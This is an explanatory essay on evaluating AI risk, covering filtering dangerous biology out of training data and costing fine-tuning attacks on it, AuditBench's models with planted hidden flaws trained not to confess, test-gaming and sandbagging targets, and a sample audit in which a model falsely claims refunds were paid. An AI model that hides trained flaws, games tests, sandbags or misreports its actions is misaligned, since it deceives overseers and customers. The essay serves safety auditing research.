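### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning fails because it usually hides knowledge rather than removing it. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to dangerous biology.

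Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two, which were most of them. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Many of these were harmless, but the researchers saw no decline in the model's unrelated abilities.

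The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what models with other safeguards withstood. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that other current techniques resist a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

But 10,000 steps sound more expensive than they are. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the largest attack needed about

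6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

An H100 processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about nine hours for this run, at a cost of around $35 if it rents for $4 an hour. The real run may have been several times less efficient, but it still cost far less than the $1 million or more that OpenAI assumed. It used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training. The same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $3,500 in computing. Finding enough good biology text could be a bigger obstacle for the attacker than the computing cost, but this experiment doesn't show that filtering withstands a million-dollar attack.

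O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could also use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Tests of a filtered model should therefore give it a search tool, since an attacker would use one.

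OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data hadn't been halved. After removing refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Half the data may be enough for a large model to learn the subject, but the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't enough to confirm this.

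Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Biology suits the method because much of the danger depends on specialised facts, which tend to appear in recognisable documents. A developer can remove papers on modifying viruses and still have a model that writes good software.

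Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the program handles memory, what input would make it fail and what an attacker could do next, and the same skills would let it exploit the flaw. A filter could remove tutorials on breaking into networks, but a model that programs well and has access to a terminal can work out much of what they contain by trial and error. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for such skills as an open question. To be sure that a model couldn't hack, a developer would probably have to make it much worse at programming, and few customers would want such a model.

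### A release decision with a stated margin

Since no test can establish C(B), a developer has to add a margin to L and decide whether the total is acceptable. In an example with invented numbers, a developer wants to publish a model that is good at biology. Before testing, it asks outside experts to set a limit for the model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. They choose 60%, the score at which they think a model would seriously help a small group make a biological weapon. The developer assumes the group has $1 million, six months, three machine-learning engineers and one biologist.

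| Version tested | Cost to the attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | $0 | 6% |
| Refusals removed | $500 | 31% |
| Search tool and better scaffold added | $20,000 | 39% |
| Further training in biology | $1 million | 44% |

L is 44%, well below the limit. The developer then adds:

- 4 points for the test's margin of error;
- 6 points for modifications its team missed, because a second team with the same budget once beat the first by that much on an earlier model;
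- 12 points for progress after release, because the worst-case score of an older model has risen by about 6 points a year and the developer wants to allow for two years.

The total is 44 + 22 = 66%, so the developer shouldn't publish the weights. If it had assumed an attacker with only $500, it would have started from 31%, reached 53% and published the same model. The developer therefore has to choose the budget before it sees the scores.

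The margin is a judgement, and the allowance for progress is the hardest part to defend. The developer can't withdraw the weights later, so a two-year allowance makes sense only if the developer has reason to think the model will add little danger after that, for example because better defences will be in place.

The developer could temporarily offer the model through its own servers, as part of the staged release that Casper and colleagues suggest, and continue testing. It could also train a new version on filtered data. Suppose the filtered version scores 27% after the same attacks, including the search tool. Adding the same 22-point margin gives 49%, which is low enough to publish the model. But the developer should first check that the margin is still large enough, because better search tools help an attacker more when the model lacks the knowledge itself.

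A competitor may already have published a model that scores 42% under the same attacks. The developer could argue that its unfiltered model adds only 2 points to what attackers have. OpenAI gave this kind of comparison extra weight for gpt-oss because it couldn't withdraw the model later. But if ten developers in a row each add 2 points, the best available model goes from 42% to 62%, which exceeds the experts' limit, even though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

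## Judging an AI auditor and reporting its findings

Auditors make mistakes, which is why a developer might add a margin for the attacks its own team missed. An AI auditor can miss a flaw that exists or report one that doesn't. To measure how often it misses flaws, researchers plant known flaws in models and count how many it finds.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others are narrow. For example, one makes the model favour Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another makes it give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

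The researchers planted each flaw in two ways:

- In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the flaw, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the flaw. A system prompt then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

At this point the models sometimes admitted their flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts after transcript training and 51% after document training. The researchers therefore trained the models against confessing, in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the models learned only by imitating answers that revealed nothing. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it worked better. Combining the 14 flaws with two ways of planting them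 and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

The auditor agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that its target had a planted flaw, and it could write 25,000 tokens before submitting up to ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another AI model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
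|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling of the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues text that isn't formatted as a chat. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results to the agent. Without the helper, none of the three methods was better than chat alone.

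Petri records scored low partly because most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, while most of AuditBench's flaws don't. The records helped the agent find models that agree with users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 audits using chat alone to 41. But success on models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 audits to 37.

How the researchers trained the target affected the agent's success rate about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, and in 22.2% of audits of transcript-trained models with KTO. On the transcript-trained KTO models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and most lowered it.

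The best tool's results show the same divide. It succeeded in 58.0% of audits overall and in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% for transcript-trained ones. The documents describe the flaw, so a model trained on them may reproduce those descriptions when it continues raw text. Nobody knows which type of target is most like a model with a real hidden flaw, so anyone who quotes the 58.0% should also quote the range.

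### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having another model judge whether their output pointed to the flaw. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They identify three causes:

- **The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried it.
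- **The tool distracts the agent.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to flaws they didn't have, and the agent spent its budget investigating them.
- **The agent doesn't see what the evidence means.** One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

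Sometimes the agent does make good use of a tool. One document-trained model is biased against AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and 14 with activation oracles.

Developers of auditing tools should therefore test them with the agent that will use them. A more capable agent might also get more out of the same tools. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* considers the agent, not the tools, to be AuditBench's bottleneck.

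### What the benchmark leaves open

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. An audit counts as successful if one of the agent's ten guesses is correct, even if the other nine are wrong. In a real audit, the agent wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and somebody would have to investigate all ten.

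The targets may also be too easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that auditors can read, while a flaw that develops gradually during a model's main training may not leave such traces. Strategic models can mislead auditing methods in ways that planted flaws don't reproduce.

The researchers' list of planted flaws was incomplete too. When they had an AI model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour, they found that some targets kept going after their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all from models trained with KTO. It happened because, on average, 11.2% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. An agent that reported this real flaw would have received no credit. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every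 experiment.

A planted flaw can also turn out weaker than intended. If a target hardly ever shows its flaw, a failed audit is weak evidence about the auditor's ability. AuditBench includes smaller versions of its models, made from Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used only seven of these, chosen by criteria fixed in advance, including how clearly each model showed its flaw.

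### When most alarms are false

Serious flaws are probably rare among uploaded models, so false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models have a serious flaw, and that an auditor detects 58% of flawed models, as the best AuditBench tool did, and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The 5% is an assumption, since AuditBench doesn't report a false alarm rate.

| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
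|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 10 | about 6 | about 4 |
| Sound | 9,990 | about 500 | about 9,490 |

Only about 1 in 87 flagged models is really flawed. At $2,000 for each deep audit, checking all the flagged models would cost about $1 million and confirm six flaws at most. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of models with a flaw, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising d to 100% would give ten true alarms and still about 500 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, f would have to fall to about 0.058%, or one false alarm per 1,700 sound models.

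A second audit of the flagged models would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first. With the same two rates, it would leave about 3 flawed models and 25 sound ones. But the second auditor may accept the first one's alarm. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor that reviewed the work of chains of AI agents and was told that there might be no defect. When an agent in a Claude chain had raised a false alarm about sound work, the auditor still blamed an agent in 62.6% of cases, compared with 40.4% of cases with a real defect. A second auditor should therefore not be told why a model is on its list, and the list should include some models that nobody flagged.

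Few studies measure false alarms on whole models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the three models hadn't been trained to hide the sabotage, and two harmless models are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

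A tool can also have a high detection rate partly because it reports so much. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of audits on an earlier version of AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the researchers acknowledge a high false-positive rate. On the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it reported were made up, based on the add-on's training examples.

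They also tried the add-on on the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. With it, 33.0% of the models' replies included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of replies from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. A reply from a sandbagging model is therefore only about twice as likely to include such a claim. If 1% of models sandbag, one such claim raises the chance that a particular model is sandbagging to about 2%.

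### What an audit with no failures shows

An auditor who finds no failures can still calculate how common failures might be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By this rule, known as the rule of three, an auditor that sees no failures in 300 conversations can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The approximation is poor for small samples. For Treutlein and colleagues' two harmless models, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% on the false-alarm rate.

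The rule also shows how hard it would be to prove that an auditor is good enough for screening uploads. To establish a false-alarm rate below 0.058%, somebody would have to run the auditor on about 5,200 models known to be sound and get no false alarms.

The limit on the false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tested a scanner for malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, and found no false alarms on 270 harmless skills. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.1%, and the paper's slightly more cautious method gives 1.4%. But the researchers generated the harmless skills themselves, and they note that real skills often run other programs and connect to the internet, which would be a harder test.

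A detector's false-alarm rate can differ greatly between kinds of input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that look for malicious instructions in what an AI agent reads. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Testing it only on web pages, even a thousand of them, would not have revealed this problem.

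For the same reason, a million harmless conversations say almost nothing about a backdoor's trigger.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario often aren't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits with Petri that test whether a model weakens the controls on it when it has the chance. Each model runs through each of 16 scenarios 20 times, for 320 audits. If none of the 320 showed a violation, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.9%. But if the scenario largely determines what the model does, the repetitions add very little, so there are effectively only 16 trials and the exact limit is 17%. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually write more scenarios instead of repeating the same ones.

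The Beam audits also exclude records if the judge concludes that the model recognised a test, the setup was invalid, or the model never reached the point of decision. This is sensible, but it reduces the sample size and adds another step where the judge can make a mistake. The auditor should report how many records it excluded and why.

### Shared blind spots

Using several AI models as auditors can catch more mistakes than using one, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answer. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

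*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this for forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. When k forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Errors in forecasting may not carry over to auditing, but three AI judges who agree are probably much weaker evidence than they seem.

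An auditor who uses an open-weight judge can easily choose one related to the target, because many open models come from the same few families. If a Qwen model judges a Qwen derivative, both may have learned the same false claim about a medicine, in which case the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. The lineage tests used to identify a target can also show whether the judge is related to it.

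A judge from a different model family is usually better, though not always. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had one model check another's answers to questions with misleading cues. When the cue was an appeal to authority, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.0% with a checker from its own family. A checker from a different family did better on three of the four types of cue. The best checker depended on the type of cue.

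Researchers have also worried that AI judges favour their own work. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a study in which AI monitors were up to five times as likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous turn. The problem may be smaller when a judge compares finished answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of this bias and found that uncertainty about the right answer explained about 90% of the effect on average. An uncertain judge may pick its own answer for reasons other than having written it. An auditor should still avoid letting a model judge itself, but shared errors are probably the more serious concern.

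### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's raw count can be badly wrong even when the judge is fairly accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the same records, to measure two rates. Sensitivity, d, is the share of bad conversations that the judge marks as bad. Specificity, s, is the share of good conversations that it marks as good. If the judge marks a share m of all conversations as bad, the true share is about

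t = (m − (1 − s)) / (d − (1 − s))

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it marks 8% of a model's conversations as deceptive. The estimated true rate of deception is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. At that rate, more than half the conversations it marked were honest. If it had marked 5%, the estimate would be zero, because false positives alone would produce that many.

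Simple agreement with people is less informative. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%). But when only 2% of conversations are deceptive, a judge that never flags any as deceptive will still agree with people about 98% of the time. Auditors who look for rare behaviour therefore need to report sensitivity separately. To estimate it, they need enough conversations that people have labelled as bad. With 50 of them, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

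The two rates can also differ between targets. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of a parent's honest replies as dishonest and 8% of a derivative's, perhaps because the derivative writes in a more emotional style. The derivative will look worse even if it is equally honest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says that anyone who uses one set of rates for several models has to justify it. It also warns that when two models are nearly equal, a small remaining bias can reverse the result.

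### Repeating the audit

Unlike an audit of an open-weight model, an audit of a closed one is hard to repeat without the developer's agreement. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house evaluations on each other's public models. This gave each company an outside check, but nobody else could take part.

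Rerunning an audit with the same program on the same model file will reveal a copying error or a lucky result, but it will also repeat any mistake in the scenarios. Repeating it with a different auditor model and judge will show how much the result depends on them. The strongest confirmation comes from a different method, for example when a comparison with the parent model points to the same flaw as a series of conversations.

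Replication is just as useful for checking the auditing methods. Anthropic rebuilt the secretive model from its 2025 auditing game, following the original three stages of training, and Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on the open-weight version. The add-on revealed 16 of the model's 52 trained behaviours but not the objective behind them, which was to score highly with reward models. Reporting only that the add-on "worked" on this model would leave out the most important finding, its failure to reveal that objective.

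Results can also change when researchers correct their own work. Sheshadri and colleagues first reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone, then 35.5% in a later version of the paper. The difference is small, but anyone comparing a new tool with AuditBench's results has to use the same version of the models and the agent.

### A model audit statement

An audit report should let readers tell whether the findings apply to their own copy of the model, and let another auditor repeat the work. It must therefore identify the AI auditor as precisely as it identifies the target model. It should also list any background material the auditor received, since Slater and colleagues found that such material could change the scores considerably. For results that depend on a judge, the report should state whether the auditor corrected them for the judge's errors, how people checked the judge, and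 which kinds of chance variation the margins of error cover.

The following statement is for an invented customer-service model, and all its numbers are invented too.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| File | Heron-8B-Support, uploaded on 3 November 2026, with the full hash attached. The upload has no signature. A weight comparison confirms that it derives from Heron-8B. |
| Configuration | 16-bit weights, the developer's recommended system prompt and settings, and simulated tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. |
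| Auditor and judge | Two models from different families, neither related to Heron, with exact versions attached. The auditor had the model card and no other background material. |
| Methods | 30 customer-service scenarios, run 20 times each; a comparison with Heron-8B on 1,000 prompts; a search for fixed trigger phrases that make the model reveal customer data. |
| Budget | $900 of computing and 12 hours of human reading, completed on 20 November 2026. |
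| Exclusions | We dropped 24 of the 600 conversations because the simulated tools failed, which left 576. |
| Findings | In two scenarios about refunds, the model told customers that it had paid them when it hadn't. This happened in 9 of 38 conversations (24%, with a 95% interval of 11 to 40%). People read and confirmed all nine. |
| Bounds | The judge found no deception in the other 538 conversations, and people found none in a random sample of 100 of them. If the judge missed nothing, the rate is below about 0.6% for conversations in these 28 scenarios. New scenarios could bring out deception that these did not. |
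| Reliability of the audit | The same procedure found 14 of 20 flaws that we had planted in copies of the model (70%, interval 46 to 88%). It wrongly flagged 3 of 40 copies that we had trained on harmless data (8%, interval 2 to 20%). |
| Not tested | Copies that somebody has modified, triggers that depend on a subject or situation, languages other than English, and any tools not listed above. |
| Expiry | The statement no longer applies if the weights, system prompt or tools change. It needs review if anyone reports a flaw in Heron-8B or in the auditor, and in any case by 20 May 2027. |
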